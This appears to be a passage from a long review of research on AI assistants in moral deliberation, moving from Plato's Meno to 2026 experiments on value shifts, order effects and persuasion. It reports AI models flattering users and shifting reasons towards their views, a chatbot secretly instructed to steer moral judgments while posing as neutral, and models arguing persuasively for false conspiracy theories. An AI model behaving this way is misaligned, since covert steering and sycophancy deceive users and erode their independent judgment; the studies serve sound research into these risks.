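Meno begins by saying that men, women, children and slaves each have their own kind of virtue. Socrates gets him to agree that health and strength are the same in a man as in a woman, and asks whether virtue is too. Meno won't agree, because virtue seems to him unlike health and strength. Socrates then asks whether anyone can manage a city or a household well without justice and moderation. Meno says no, and a few questions later he agrees that all human beings are good in the same way.

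Later, Meno suggests that virtue is the desire for good things and the ability to get them. Socrates asks whether getting them unjustly would still be virtue, and Meno concedes that it would not. Socrates then complains that Meno has used justice, which is only one part of virtue, to define the whole. Perlman asks in a note whether this is fair, since Socrates himself replaced a longer list of virtues with justice. In other notes, Perlman points out that Socrates changes Meno's word "desire" to "wanting" and drops ability from the definition, while Meno keeps agreeing.

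Meno compares Socrates to a fish that numbs whatever touches it. He says he has made many speeches about virtue and now cannot even say what it is. When the boy becomes just as unsure about the square, Socrates argues that the numbness has done him good. Socrates is plainly right, because the boy had been sure of something false. It is harder to tell whether the numbness did Meno good. He may have lost confidence because his view was shallow, or because the terms kept changing during the conversation.

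### The proposal for a Socratic moral assistant

The philosophers Francisco Lara and Jan Deckers proposed in 2020 that an AI system could question people about their moral views, as Socrates did. In earlier proposals, a machine would take a person's values as given and work out what they implied. Lara and Deckers objected that this would leave the person passive and her values unexamined. Their assistant would ask for her reasons, check her facts, point out vague concepts and bad logic, and leave the conclusion to her.

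In *Can Generative AI help people navigate Radical Moral Disagreements?*, Hohnen-Ford, Chen and colleagues (2026) review the wider debate about artificial moral advisors. Some philosophers share the hope that questions will strengthen people's own reasoning, whereas a machine that acted as a moral authority would replace it. Leuenberger, a critic the paper discusses, worries that an advisor tailored to one person will extrapolate cautiously from that person's existing beliefs and so narrow their moral development. Leuenberger would prefer a general advisor that shows people competing views.

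Hohnen-Ford and colleagues add their own objection, that such advisors treat moral difficulty as a fault in one person's reasoning, such as inconsistency or a failure to live up to her values. But opponents in the most bitter disputes often hold coherent views, and questions that test for consistency do little for someone who is already consistent. The computer models of reflective equilibrium support this objection, since their simulated reasoners reached many coherent but incompatible sets of views.

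### CONSIDER, a prototype for disagreement

Hohnen-Ford and colleagues built a prototype called CONSIDER, which gives the user an opponent. They take the idea from John Stuart Mill, who argued that people who never meet serious opposition hold their beliefs out of habit. A conversation has five stages, with separate AI agents for different tasks:

1. The user picks a subject, such as immigration, abortion or war, and narrows it to something concrete, for instance whether a particular military action was justified.
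2. An agent asks what she believes, why, and how strongly. It writes a summary, which she confirms or corrects.
3. A second agent turns the summary into a profile of someone who disagrees with her, with core values, commitments that person would never give up, and a main reason for rejecting her view.
4. A third agent argues from this profile. It also asks her to clarify her reasoning, and tries to find out whether the two sides disagree about facts or about values.
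5. Other models analyse the transcript. They list points of agreement and disagreement, assess how much humility she showed, and rate how far values such as autonomy and fairness featured.

The designers fix the opponent's profile before the argument starts so that the opponent doesn't drift towards the user's wording and assumptions. They want users to understand their own values better, not to converge or even moderate their views. They note that a user who moves from 7 to 4 on a scale about immigration may have reconsidered, but may also have been tired or have deferred to the machine.

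Nobody yet knows whether CONSIDER achieves this. Sixteen experts tried it at a seminar in February 2026 and discussed its risks, but the designers have not measured its effects on users. They worry that some people will harden their views when challenged, or treat the conversation as a contest. They also worry that users will gradually adopt the system's vocabulary for their own values, especially at the second stage.

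Everything later depends on that stage. Suppose the nurse says she need not give away a tenth of her income because her kids come first. The agent might summarise this as a belief in special duties to family, or as a belief that people may spend what they earn as they choose. She might confirm either one as close enough, but they would lead to different arguments. The first would produce an opponent who thinks strangers matter as much as relatives, and the second an opponent who doubts that she deserves her whole salary.

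User evidence for other question-only assistants is just as thin. Hassan, Aboromi and Unkelos-Shpigel (2026), in *Trust by Design*, built a chatbot for students that asks one question at a time and refuses to advise or interpret. They report much better ratings from the three participants who had the dialogue than from the control group, which was one person. One of the three said the bot tells you that you are thinking correctly whether you are or not, even though the designers had tried to remove all praise and judgment.

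### Leading without asserting anything

A mathematics tutor can choose its next question by comparing the pupil's answer with the correct one and asking about whatever is missing. A moral assistant has to choose its questions some other way. It might look for inconsistencies in what the person says, but an inconsistency involves at least two beliefs, and she is more likely to give up the one the assistant asks about. It might follow up whatever she seems to care about, and so help her elaborate the view she came with. Or it might ask about the answers that seem doubtful in light of its training, in which case it treats its own moral opinions as the correct answers, though nobody has checked them.

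*Boundaries and Bridges*, a paper on counselling and theories of learning, observes that a Socratic questioner keeps considerable control over the context and tempo of a conversation and over what counts as a valid insight. It argues that supposedly non-directive counselling doesn't remove this imbalance, so counsellors can only manage it ethically.

An assistant could shift a group's views just by choosing whom to question. Imagine 100 people, half of whom think they ought to give a tenth of their income to charity. Suppose that whenever the assistant asks people to defend their answer, one in five of them switches sides. If it questions everyone, equal numbers switch each way and the split stays at 50–50. If it questions only those who favour giving, 40 of them are left after one round, 32 after two and about 26 after three. The assistant has asserted nothing, and each of its questions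 may be reasonable. Someone who read a single transcript would find nothing wrong with it, because the bias comes from questioning only one side. Only experiments can show whether real assistants told to stay neutral have effects like this.

Defenders of Socratic assistants reply that a question, unlike a recommendation, leaves the person free to refuse its premise. Meno refused one when Socrates compared virtue to health. The Argentine replication provides some evidence for their view. Pezzatti and colleagues report that the great majority of answers that differed from the boy's were mathematically correct, so people who knew better did not repeat his mistakes just to fit the script. CONSIDER also asks users to correct its summary before it continues. Friends, priests and teachers choose their questions as well, so it would be odd to object only when machines do it.

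This is a good reply when a person can recognise a bad premise. But the participants who resisted the boy's errors knew some geometry, and someone who has never thought about a moral question has less knowledge to draw on. Meno's own refusal lasted only a few questions, until Socrates found another route to the same conclusion. People may also agree just to get to the end. In the British trial, the most common reason tutors edited the AI model's messages was to adjust the pace, often because pupils had lost patience with more questions. Being free to refuse a premise also doesn't protect people from an assistant that never raises the other side. A popular assistant could leave out the same thing in millions of conversations, whereas a person's friends leave out different things.

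A moral version of the transfer test could at least show whether someone had merely followed the script. A week after the nurse decided that she ought to give, a researcher could ask her, with no assistant present, whether she ought to spend her free weekends volunteering, and why. If she could not connect the two cases, she probably never understood the reasons she had agreed to. If she could, she would have a principle of her own, but she might have learned the opposite principle from a different series of questions and passed the test just as well.

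## Two kinds of chatbot: one told to stay neutral, one told to persuade

Several teams ran experiments in 2026 that can show whether an AI assistant steers the people who use it. Some tested a non-directive assistant, instructed to help users think without recommending a conclusion. Others tested a directed chatbot, instructed to move users' judgment in a chosen direction.

### Ten minutes with a thinking partner

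Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, asked 200 American adults to advise strangers on three real dilemmas from Reddit. In one, an 18-year-old with a sports scholarship wants to become a personal trainer, but his stepfather wants him to study law to protect the family's reputation. In another, a man is about to move two hours away from a family that relies on him for rent and for the care of a younger sibling. The third is about a better-paid job in a different city. Each dilemma set the writer's interests against those of people close to them. After each one, participants wrote their advice and answered a questionnaire about their own values.

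Before advising on the second dilemma, 150 participants discussed it with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini (50 with each). They could move on after sending five messages or after ten minutes. All three models had the same instructions to act as a thinking partner and not to argue for any value, recommend an action or settle the dilemma. The 50 participants in the control group instead read a fixed AI-written text of about 350 words that restated the considerations in the dilemma. Nobody used AI for the first or third dilemma.

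The questionnaire consists of short portraits of people, and participants rate how much each person is like them, from 1 (not like me at all) to 6 (very much like me). It is based on a theory by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, who arranges values in a circle so that neighbouring values fit together and opposite ones conflict. Personal values such as independence, achievement and power fill one half of the circle, and social values such as security, tradition and concern for others fill the other. Rahman and colleagues subtracted each participant's average rating of the social portraits from their average rating of the personal ones, so someone who averages 4.2 on the personal portraits and 4.6 on the social ones scores −0.4. The researchers split the questionnaire into three matching forms so that nobody rated the same portrait twice.

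After the first dilemma, all four groups rated social values slightly above personal ones, with average scores between −0.29 and −0.47. After the second, the three groups that had talked with an AI model rated personal values higher. Compared with the control group, scores rose by 0.43 points more in the ChatGPT group, 0.38 more in the Claude group and 0.31 more in the Gemini group, or between 0.37 and 0.51 standard deviations. Scores rose mainly because participants gave higher ratings to the portraits about achievement and power. Their ratings of concern for others hardly fell.

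The effect was short-lived. After the third dilemma, the chat groups differed from the control group by less than a tenth of a point. About two thirds of this narrowing came from the chat groups moving back, and the rest came from the control group's scores continuing to drift towards personal values.

Even an effect that lasts minutes could matter, since people often decide during a conversation or just after it. Rahman and colleagues cite research suggesting that the values active at the moment of judgment best predict what a person chooses. But they did not score which option participants recommended, so it is unclear whether the shift made anyone's advice more self-interested.

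The cause of the shift is also unclear. Rahman and colleagues suspect that the models passed on their own bias, because earlier studies found that commercial models' answers resemble the values of people in rich Western countries. The experiment cannot confirm this, because participants who talked with a model also spent about four minutes longer on the second dilemma than those who read the text, and had to put their thoughts into words. In every dilemma, the person asking for advice had plans that clashed with somebody else's wishes. Thinking for ten minutes about how to help that person might make anyone attend more to personal ambitions, with or without AI. A control group that spent the same time writing alone about the dilemma would help separate these explanations.

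### Moving the same way without becoming more alike

Even if three companies' models all push people towards personal values, their users won't necessarily end up with similar values. A conversation that adds 0.4 to everyone's score leaves people as far apart as before, like the fixed-weight people in the worked example.

Rahman and colleagues tested for convergence by measuring how far each participant's values lay from the average of the others in the same group. These distances had not shrunk significantly straight after the conversations. After the third dilemma, people in the chat groups were more alike than those in the control group, but only in how sharply they distinguished between their most and least important values. There was no sign that they had come to agree on which values those were. With 50 people in each group, though, the study could have missed a modest convergence.

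The advice participants wrote showed a similar pattern. It resembled what their model had told them more than what it had told someone else about the same dilemma, so they had borrowed words and ideas from their own conversations. But people who had used the same model did not write detectably more similar advice than people who had used different models.

So an assistant can shift where everyone's values end up without changing the differences between people. A researcher who checked only whether users were starting to sound alike would miss this influence, and users might not notice it either. How much participants liked or trusted their model did not predict how far their values moved.

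The experiment provides weaker evidence on whether the choice of assistant matters. The largest difference between two models was 0.15 points, but the study could reliably detect only differences of about 0.37 points or more, which is roughly the size of the whole effect. One model could have had twice as much influence as another without the study detecting it. All three models also had the same instructions and opening question, which probably made them more alike than in ordinary use.

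### A chatbot with a hidden aim

Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, tested a directed chatbot on 53 young adults in Hong Kong. Participants read eight short descriptions of bad behaviour, such as a manager promoting a relative who does poor work or a teacher hitting a pupil's hand with a ruler for falling asleep. They rated each act from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral), talked with a chatbot for five minutes, and rated the act again. The directed chatbot discussed four of the acts with them, while for the other four a second chatbot made small talk about subjects such as cats and dogs.

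The first chatbot had secret instructions to make a participant more lenient if her rating was above 5 and stricter if it was below 5. At exactly 5, it picked a direction at random. Its prompt still described it as an "empathetic ethics dialogue coach with neutral position" and instructed it to use questions and comparisons. To make someone stricter, it might ask about lasting harm or victims she had overlooked, and to make her more lenient, it might ask what pressure the wrongdoer was under or whether the damage could be undone. The chatbot would have looked to the participant much like a Socratic assistant, because its aim affected only which considerations it raised.

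The table gives the average ratings of the 26 participants whom the chatbot pushed in both directions and who answered a follow-up survey two weeks later.

| Conversation | Before | Straight after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for a stricter judgment | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Chatbot argued for a more lenient judgment | 7.49 | 7.10 | 6.97 |
| Small talk | 5.40 | 5.40 | 5.37 |

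Among all 47 people who answered the follow-up, the shift toward leniency was a little larger, with ratings falling from 7.48 to 6.98 and then to 6.81. Teng and colleagues say the effects grew stronger over the two weeks, but the changes between the second and third ratings were not statistically significant.

They also conclude that participants did not notice the attempt to influence them, on the grounds that participants found both chatbots equally likeable and convincing. That is weak evidence, since a person can like a chatbot and still notice that it is trying to persuade them. Nobody asked participants whether they thought the chatbot had an aim.

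### Would the ratings have moved anyway?

The chatbot always pushed towards the middle of the scale, and ratings tend to drift that way anyway. Suppose the nurse usually rates the teacher's behaviour at about 6.5, but her answer varies by a point or two from day to day. If she gives it an 8 today, her next rating will probably be lower, even if nobody talks to her before then. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. So if an experiment selects people's high ratings and has a chatbot try to lower them, the chatbot can seem to succeed even if it has no effect.

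The small-talk ratings in the table are inconclusive because they combine high and low first ratings. A fall in the high ones would cancel a rise in the low ones and leave the average at 5.4. The study's overall index of persuasion has a similar problem. For the acts people discussed, it counts any movement towards the middle as a success, but for the other acts, opposite movements cancel out.

Teng and colleagues recognised the risk of regression to the mean, so they split the small-talk ratings into those that began above 5 and those that began below it. Straight after the conversations, neither set had moved reliably, whereas ratings of the acts people had discussed had moved in both directions. Some of these comparisons involved only about 20 people, but they are good evidence that the immediate shift was real. Regression is also unlikely within five minutes, because people remember the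 number they have just given.

Two weeks later, the ratings that the chatbot had lowered were roughly unchanged, which Teng and colleagues take as proof that the persuasion lasted. But the high ratings in the small-talk condition had also fallen by then, closing at least part of the gap. The researchers do not report whether ratings of the discussed acts moved further over the full two weeks than ratings of undiscussed acts that started at similar levels, which is the comparison needed to show a lasting effect. The stricter judgments are better evidence because they rose by about a point and a half in total, although the low ratings in the small-talk condition also drifted upwards.

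Another limitation is that the second chatbot never mentioned the wrongdoing, so any discussion of it might have had the same effect as a biased one. Someone who thinks an act is terrible may soften a little after five minutes of considering both sides. Choosing the direction of persuasion by coin toss would have solved both problems, because the chatbot would then have tried to push some people's high ratings even higher.

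### Why one shift faded and the other lasted

One shift disappeared within a single session, while the other apparently lasted two weeks. Teng and colleagues suggest that AI persuasion may last unusually long because a chatbot can tailor its arguments so closely to the person. They compare their result with a study in which the influence of other people's opinions wore off within three days. But their experiment had no human persuader, and it differs from the earlier study in many other ways.

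A simpler explanation is that the two teams measured different things. In Hong Kong, participants answered the same question about the same act three times. Anyone who remembered a good point about the teacher, or just their own last answer, could give the same answer again. In the American study, participants read a new dilemma before the last questionnaire and rated new portraits. Remembering a point about one family's quarrel would have helped little with either. The researchers did not later ask participants about the dilemma they had discussed, though the conversation may have had a more lasting effect on their views about it.

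On this view, a conversation can have a lasting effect on the question discussed but only a temporary one on a person's wider priorities. Two other findings from Hong Kong fit this. Participants also rated how much punishment each wrongdoer deserved, and those ratings did not change consistently, although someone who had become stricter might be expected to punish more. The small-talk ratings also hardly changed on average, but that is less informative because the chatbot had pushed in both directions. The study's title refers to changes in moral values, but the study measured people's verdicts on particular acts and retested them on the same ones.

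This explanation is incomplete, because shifts in general values can last. Rahman and colleagues cite an experiment in which a 30-minute exercise designed to make people care more about others still had a detectable effect on their values four weeks later. That exercise was longer than the AI conversations and had a definite aim. Both differences might matter, but no experiment has yet varied them separately. Researchers could test the effect of the aim by having people discuss the same dilemmas for the same amount of time with neutral or directed chatbots, then asking everyone about both old and new cases two weeks later.

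### An AI partner before a group discussion

If a person keeps thinking after the AI conversation, later influences may also outweigh its effect. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2026) studied 1,173 Americans who discussed a public policy, such as police use of live facial recognition, by text in groups of three. Before the discussion, the researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three seven-minute activities. Some talked with a non-directive AI model that asked what they believed, what they actually knew, and how an opponent might reason. Others answered much the same questions alone in writing. The rest watched an unrelated video.

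Participants gave their opinion of the policy on a seven-point scale at the start, after the seven minutes, and after the discussion.

| Activity before the discussion | Changed their answer during it | Average shift by then | Average shift by the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI conversation | 30.1% | 0.42 | 0.73 |
| Written exercise | 23.0% | 0.30 | 0.76 |
| Unrelated video | 17.4% | 0.24 | 0.79 |

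The last two columns count movement in either direction. The AI conversation caused more people to reconsider early on, but by the end the groups had moved about the same distance. The average direction of change did not differ between groups either. Li and colleagues conclude that the assistant led people to change their minds sooner without steering them.

Of the recent experiments with AI, this one comes closest to showing that different routes lead to the same place. It also shows how much apparent change is noise, since one in six people gave a different answer after watching an unrelated video. Beyond that noise, the AI conversation moved answers by only about 0.18 points. However, people can move equally far and end up in different places, and opposite effects on individuals would cancel out in the averages.

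All three routes also ended with a group discussion, which may have evened out the differences between them, as the Sunday session may have done in New Haven. Someone who reflects only with an AI system doesn't have that discussion. Before it took place, people's views differed slightly depending on which activity they had done. For instance, those who had done the written exercise held somewhat more extreme opinions than those who had watched the video. People who had talked with the AI model reported understanding their opponents' reasons better than either of the other groups, and their later discussions scored higher for quality.

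### Advice before and after a first decision

The AI partner in that trial began by asking people what they already thought. An assistant could instead give its view before the person has formed one, which may change how much influence it has. Julius Wolff, a psychologist at the University of Regensburg, tested both arrangements across four studies in *What Should (A)I Do?* (2026). Participants received advice before deciding in the first three studies and after deciding in the fourth.

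Advice that came first could strongly influence people's choices. In the third study, participants sometimes received the same recommendation from an AI model and a human adviser. In everyday dilemmas, jointly recommending the selfish option multiplied the odds of participants choosing it by nearly six. In life-and-death dilemmas, jointly recommending the sacrifice of one person to save others multiplied the odds of that choice by about eight. In the first study, however, a single adviser's recommendation to make the sacrifice had little effect, and advice against it was more persuasive.

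In the fourth study, 356 people made a choice in each of four dilemmas, read two sentences of advice, and then reported how likely they were to choose the same way again. When the advice opposed their first choice, they reversed it 15 per cent of the time. They followed advice labelled as ChatGPT's in 13 per cent of these cases and advice labelled as another participant's in 17 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The words were the same under both labels, so this shows that people did not discount advice for coming from a machine. The study did not test whether a real AI model argues better or worse than a person.

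Advice reversed some choices much more often than others. In the footbridge case, 32 per cent of those who had chosen to push the man changed their minds when advised against it, but only 5 per cent of those who had refused were persuaded to push him. In the two everyday dilemmas, 35 and 25 per cent of those who had first chosen selfishly followed advice to be generous, while 11 and 10 per cent of those who had chosen generously followed advice to be selfish. Wolff's explanation is that people accept correction more easily when it moves them towards what social norms approve. The footbridge figures also fit the earlier finding that refusing to push is an unusually firm judgment, which the order of cases barely affects. But only 31 people received advice against pushing, and in the everyday dilemmas a formal test did not confirm that selfish choices were more easily overturned.

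Wolff also reports that people's ratings moved towards the advice even when they kept their original choice. The analysis does not support this, because it covers only cases in which the advice opposed the first choice. Everyone who received selfish advice had therefore started out generous, and vice versa, so the difference between the two groups' later ratings may just reflect where they started.

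This research cannot show whether people should make up their minds before they consult an assistant, because the studies differed in their dilemmas and number of advisers as well as in timing. Wolff cites earlier research in which advice influenced people less once they had decided. If that holds for moral questions, committing to an answer first would make the nurse's endpoint depend less on her assistant but more on her first impression.

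### Arguments for true and false claims

People's choice of assistant would matter less if good arguments usually beat bad ones, because a chatbot arguing for the wrong side would then persuade few people. This is hard to test on moral questions, where people disagree about which side is wrong, but researchers can test it on factual ones.

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then randomly assigned each person to an AI model that argued for or against it. Unlike in the Hong Kong study, the direction did not depend on the person's first answer, so regression to the mean cannot explain the difference between the two groups. Nearly all the theories were false. The table shows the average change in belief on a scale from 0 to 100.

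| AI model | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it | Distance between the two groups' changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 25.7 |
| GPT-4o, standard version | +11.9 | −12.9 | 24.8 |
| GPT-4o, told to use only accurate claims | +4.6 | −11.0 | 15.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 40.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 41.4 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 39.4 |

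In most versions, the model was about equally persuasive on either side. With the newer models, people's beliefs after a single conversation differed by about 40 points depending on the model's instructions. The true side had some advantage in producing very large changes in belief. In the first experiment, 16 per cent of the people who heard the case against their theory changed their belief by 40 points or more, compared with 7 per cent of those who heard the case for it.

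Telling the model to use only accurate claims cut the effect of arguing for the theories by about two thirds, partly because the model sometimes argued against the theory instead. When it did argue for the theory, it could still mislead people by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out context. This matters in moral conversations, where an assistant seldom needs to say anything false. It could tell the nurse only true things about charities and her children's needs and still lead her to either conclusion.

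The choice of model mattered too. When the researchers told GPT-5.2 to argue for the theories, it usually refused or argued against them, and belief fell by 14 points. When they gave Claude Opus 4.6 the same instruction, belief rose by 23 points. Which chatbot people talked to made a much clearer difference here than in the study of neutral thinking partners, although this difference arose from an instruction to mislead, which few users will encounter.

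People may also fail to learn which assistants deserve their trust. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had participants discuss five science and reasoning puzzles with an AI model. In the first four puzzles, the model always argued for the right answer with some participants and always for the wrong answer with others. When participants learned the correct answer after each puzzle, they came to trust the helpful model far more, and it persuaded them 67 per cent of the time, compared with 21 per cent for the unhelpful one. When they never learned the answers, the helpful model persuaded them 38 per cent of the time and the unhelpful one 48 per cent.

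Jones and colleagues found that arguing for the truth was an advantage only when people were already very confident in their own answer. People can't look up the answer to a moral question, so those who reflect with an AI system are more like the participants who never found out the right answer. They may keep trusting an assistant that argues badly or mostly flatters them. Flattery was the tactic most closely associated with successful persuasion in these experiments.

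### The order of questions

None of these experiments randomised the order of questions within a single AI conversation. They varied whether people talked with an AI model, which model it was, what its goal was, or how reliable it had been. The Hong Kong and American teams varied the order in which participants saw the cases, but to cancel out any order effects rather than measure them.

When the AI and human advisers in Wolff's third study disagreed, the position of their recommendations had no significant effect on which recommendation people followed. But the estimate was too imprecise to rule out either no effect or more than a doubling of the odds.

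The other comes from the conspiracy experiments. For ethical reasons, everyone who had heard the case for a theory then had a second conversation, in which the model admitted the deception and corrected its false claims. In the first experiment, this left people 5.8 points more sceptical than when they started. They had heard both sides and ended up closer to the one they heard last, as the halfway mover would. That might be an effect of order, or the correction might just have been more convincing, especially after an admission of lying. To find out, researchers would need a group that heard the same conversations in reverse, but it would be irresponsible to end with the lie. The nurse's question avoids this problem because there are honest arguments on both sides, and either could come last.

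## When the assistant itself depends on order and on the user's opening view

An AI assistant bases each reply on everything already in the conversation, including its own earlier replies. The order of topics can therefore change how the nurse weighs the arguments, as it did with the philosophers, and also what the assistant tells her. Even if she weighed every argument the same way in either order, she might reach different conclusions because the assistant had advised her to give money away in one conversation and to keep it in the other.

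Reversing the order of the arguments is easier when the user is a computer program, because a program can repeat the conversation with no memory of the first time.

### Forty-eight thousand simulated conversations

In *Normative Robustness as a Frontier for Non-Verifiable Reasoning in LLMs*, Tennant, Henke and colleagues (2026) tested four AI models: Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 Pro. The team, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, took 200 moral dilemmas from an existing collection, half of them everyday problems and half riskier decisions that an AI system might face. Each dilemma came with one reason for an action and one against it, and reasonable people could disagree about the answer.

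A program played the user from a script. It described the dilemma, gave both reasons, and ended by asking "So what do I do?" The researchers varied four things:

- the order of the two reasons;
- whether both reasons came in one message or in two, with a reply from the model in between;
- whether the user said she thought she should act, said she thought she should not, or gave no opinion;
- whether she later added a relevant fact, an irrelevant remark (about the weather, for example) or nothing.

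Some versions put the added fact or remark in capital letters to suggest emotion, which made no difference. Each model had 60 conversations about each dilemma. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored every model's advice from −1 (definitely don't do it) to 1 (definitely do it). On a sample of replies, its scores exactly matched those of human raters 86 per cent of the time, while the two humans matched each other 94 per cent of the time.

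Irrelevant remarks moved the models' average advice by less than 0.03 points, while relevant facts moved it by as much as 0.66. But the advice also depended on how the user presented the same two reasons. Reversing their order flipped the recommendation between acting and not acting in 13 to 22 per cent of cases, depending on the model. Spreading the reasons over two messages instead of one flipped it in 10 to 24 per cent. Every model except Claude also shifted its advice towards the user's stated opinion, by 2 to 6.5 per cent of the scale on average and by as much as 75 per cent in individual cases.

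Order had a reliable average effect only when the reasons came in separate messages, in which case the last reason had more influence on the models' advice. The table converts the study's estimates into changes in the odds that a model gives more favourable advice about the action. If a model would otherwise favour acting half the time, a 66 per cent increase in the odds means it would favour acting 62 per cent of the time.

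| Model | Reason for acting comes last, separate messages | Reason for acting comes last, same message | User favours acting instead of opposing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +66% | +2% | +85% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +55% | +10% | +77% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +48% | +4% | +2% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | +64% | +4% | +61% |

The increases of 10 per cent or less are not statistically significant. Claude's advice hardly depended on the user's opinion, but it depended on the order of her messages nearly as much as the other models' advice did. Removing an assistant's sycophancy, the tendency to shift its answers towards the user's view, would therefore not be enough to make its advice independent of the route.

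Claude was also the least responsive to relevant facts. In the dilemmas about AI systems, a new fact that favoured acting moved its advice by only 0.15 points on average. Ignoring a user's opinion is good only if the adviser still considers her reasons, since a complete dogmatist ignores both. In one conversation, a hotel guest who was wondering whether to expose the management's abuses added that she had no phone signal, that armed guards would search her luggage, and that she was leaving in two hours. Claude told her to stay safe, but complained that she had "escalated constraints to justify inaction". The complaint had some basis, because the researchers had told another AI model to invent obstacles that would change Claude's mind.

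### One dilemma in two orders

In one of the everyday dilemmas, someone with a small budget needs supplies for a local charity event. A dollar store has cheap goods, but she notices that they come from sweatshops. When the reason for buying comes first in the script, she first asks whether to buy the goods and says that the low prices would let her get everything the event needs. After the model replies, she then says that buying them means supporting unethical labour. The model replies again, and she asks what to do.

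In the reverse order, the model first responds to the point about labour, and she explains what the event needs just before the final question. By then, she has said the same things as in the original order, but the model's replies differ, and it reads them along with her words when it writes its final advice.

On average, the models moved towards the reason they had read last rather than sticking to the position in their first reply. In this dilemma, that would mean leaning more towards buying when the event's needs came second.

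Tennant and colleagues suggest that the models may be losing track of the conversation. But some of the shift may be sensible. A person who mentions sweatshop labour only after the assistant has told her to go ahead may be hinting that it bothers her more than the budget does. The researchers also note that a user might raise a later point to persuade the model. The scripted user had no such purpose, though, and if a hint seemed possible, the assistant could have asked what the user meant.

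### How much of the flipping is noise?

The researchers ran each version of each conversation only once per model. They used the setting that makes a model's output most predictable, but even then commercial models don't always give the same reply to the same text. Some verdicts would probably have flipped if the researchers had rerun identical conversations, and the figure of 13 to 22 per cent includes any such flips.

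It also includes changes that would make little practical difference. When GPT-5.4 Pro read both reasons about the dollar store in a single message, it advised buying the essentials and skipping the rest. The scoring scale treats doing part of an action as slightly positive and doing almost none of it as negative. "Buy only what you can't borrow" could be scored either way, so a small change of emphasis, or a mistake by the AI model that did the scoring, could count as a reversal.

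The direction of the flips helps to separate the effect of order from noise, because random flips should go towards the later reason about as often as towards the earlier one. If 20 verdicts in 100 flipped, 13 towards the later reason and 7 towards the earlier one, only the excess of 6 would be clear evidence that models favour the latest point. The rest might be noise, or the order might matter in different ways for different dilemmas. The average shift towards the later reason was significant, so noise cannot explain everything. But the flip rates include every difference in advice between two versions of a conversation, so they probably overstate how often the order itself changed the advice.

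The script also limits the results because a real person might answer the model's questions, object to its first reply or lose interest, and any of these could shrink or enlarge the effect. The conversations were also short, with about five exchanges at most. The study therefore measures how much the route affects the assistant's advice, but not how much it would affect a person's conclusion.

Later research points the same way, although it addresses somewhat different questions. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) gave healthcare dilemmas to 19 configurations of AI models. The models chose to allocate treatment between two patients at random 83 per cent of the time when they answered all the questions in one chat, and 64 per cent of the time when they answered each question in a fresh chat. The study's main findings held in both formats, so earlier questions affected how often the models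 chose random allocation but not which option they chose most often. *Echoes of Deeds* (2026) found that a record of past moral conduct in the conversation can affect what a model chooses next.

*Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) presented every pair of wrongs in both orders because models are known to favour an option because of its position. According to the paper, it is unsettled whether such effects are larger in models than in people. The percentages from Tennant and colleagues are not directly comparable with the trolley results, since the philosophers rated two different cases in varying order, while the models weighed two reasons about a single case.

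### When the justification shifts as well

Most tests of sycophancy check whether a model changes its final answer to agree with the user. Tennant and colleagues argue that models also change their reasons, which they call moral deliberative sycophancy. After the user said she thought she should buy the sweatshop goods, Gemini 3.1 Pro explained "why your choice makes sense", pointing out that one purchase would make no difference to global supply chains. It also gave the case against buying them, but ended by telling her to buy them and give herself some grace.

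This kind of sycophancy is harder to notice than plain agreement. A user who hears only "yes, go ahead" may suspect flattery, but one who reads four good arguments for her view will probably think she has learned something. Each argument may even be sound. Because many dilemmas have several defensible answers, a reader cannot tell from a single transcript whether the model would have defended the opposite view just as well to someone else. Finding out requires a second conversation in which only the user's opinion differs.

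The evidence for shifting reasons is weaker than the evidence for shifting verdicts. An AI model searched the replies for language that rationalised the user's view, and found more of it when she had stated a view, especially in the reply right after she stated it. It also found some when she had stated no view, so it was partly detecting a general tendency to reassure people. A stricter test would check whether the same assistant gave the same argument more weight when the argument supported the user's view.

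Models can draw on a wide range of justifications. In *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models*, Huang, Kwak and An (2026) asked models to reason about moral cases in four steps. The leading ethical theory changed, for instance from duties to consequences, in 55 to 58 per cent of moves from one step to the next. These changes need not be a fault, since the prompt asked for several perspectives and models answered less accurately when forced to keep to one theory. But they mean that a model can usually find a respectable principle for whichever conclusion the user prefers.

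### What agreement does to people

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first measured how often 11 AI models endorsed what users had done or planned to do. Human replies to general requests for advice endorsed the person's action 39 per cent of the time, and the models' average rate was 48 percentage points higher. The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a conflict. They chose only posts whose writers had behaved badly in the view of the forum's readers, and the models sided with the writer in 51 per cent of them.

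The Decoder describes a case in which someone had hung their rubbish on a tree in a park with no bins. The most popular human reply explained that the lack of bins meant visitors should take their rubbish home. GPT-4o praised the person's intention to clean up and said it was unfortunate that the park had not provided bins.

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in a conflict that someone had posted about on Reddit, where users had blamed the poster. They then read a reply that either affirmed or criticised what they had done. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with an AI model for eight rounds. Afterwards, participants rated from 1 to 7 how far they were in the right and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for example by apologising. The table shows how much higher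 or lower these ratings were among people who received affirmation.

| Experiment | Belief in being right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, varying the reply's tone | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, varying the label "human" or "AI" | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real conflict, live conversation | +1.04 | −0.49 |

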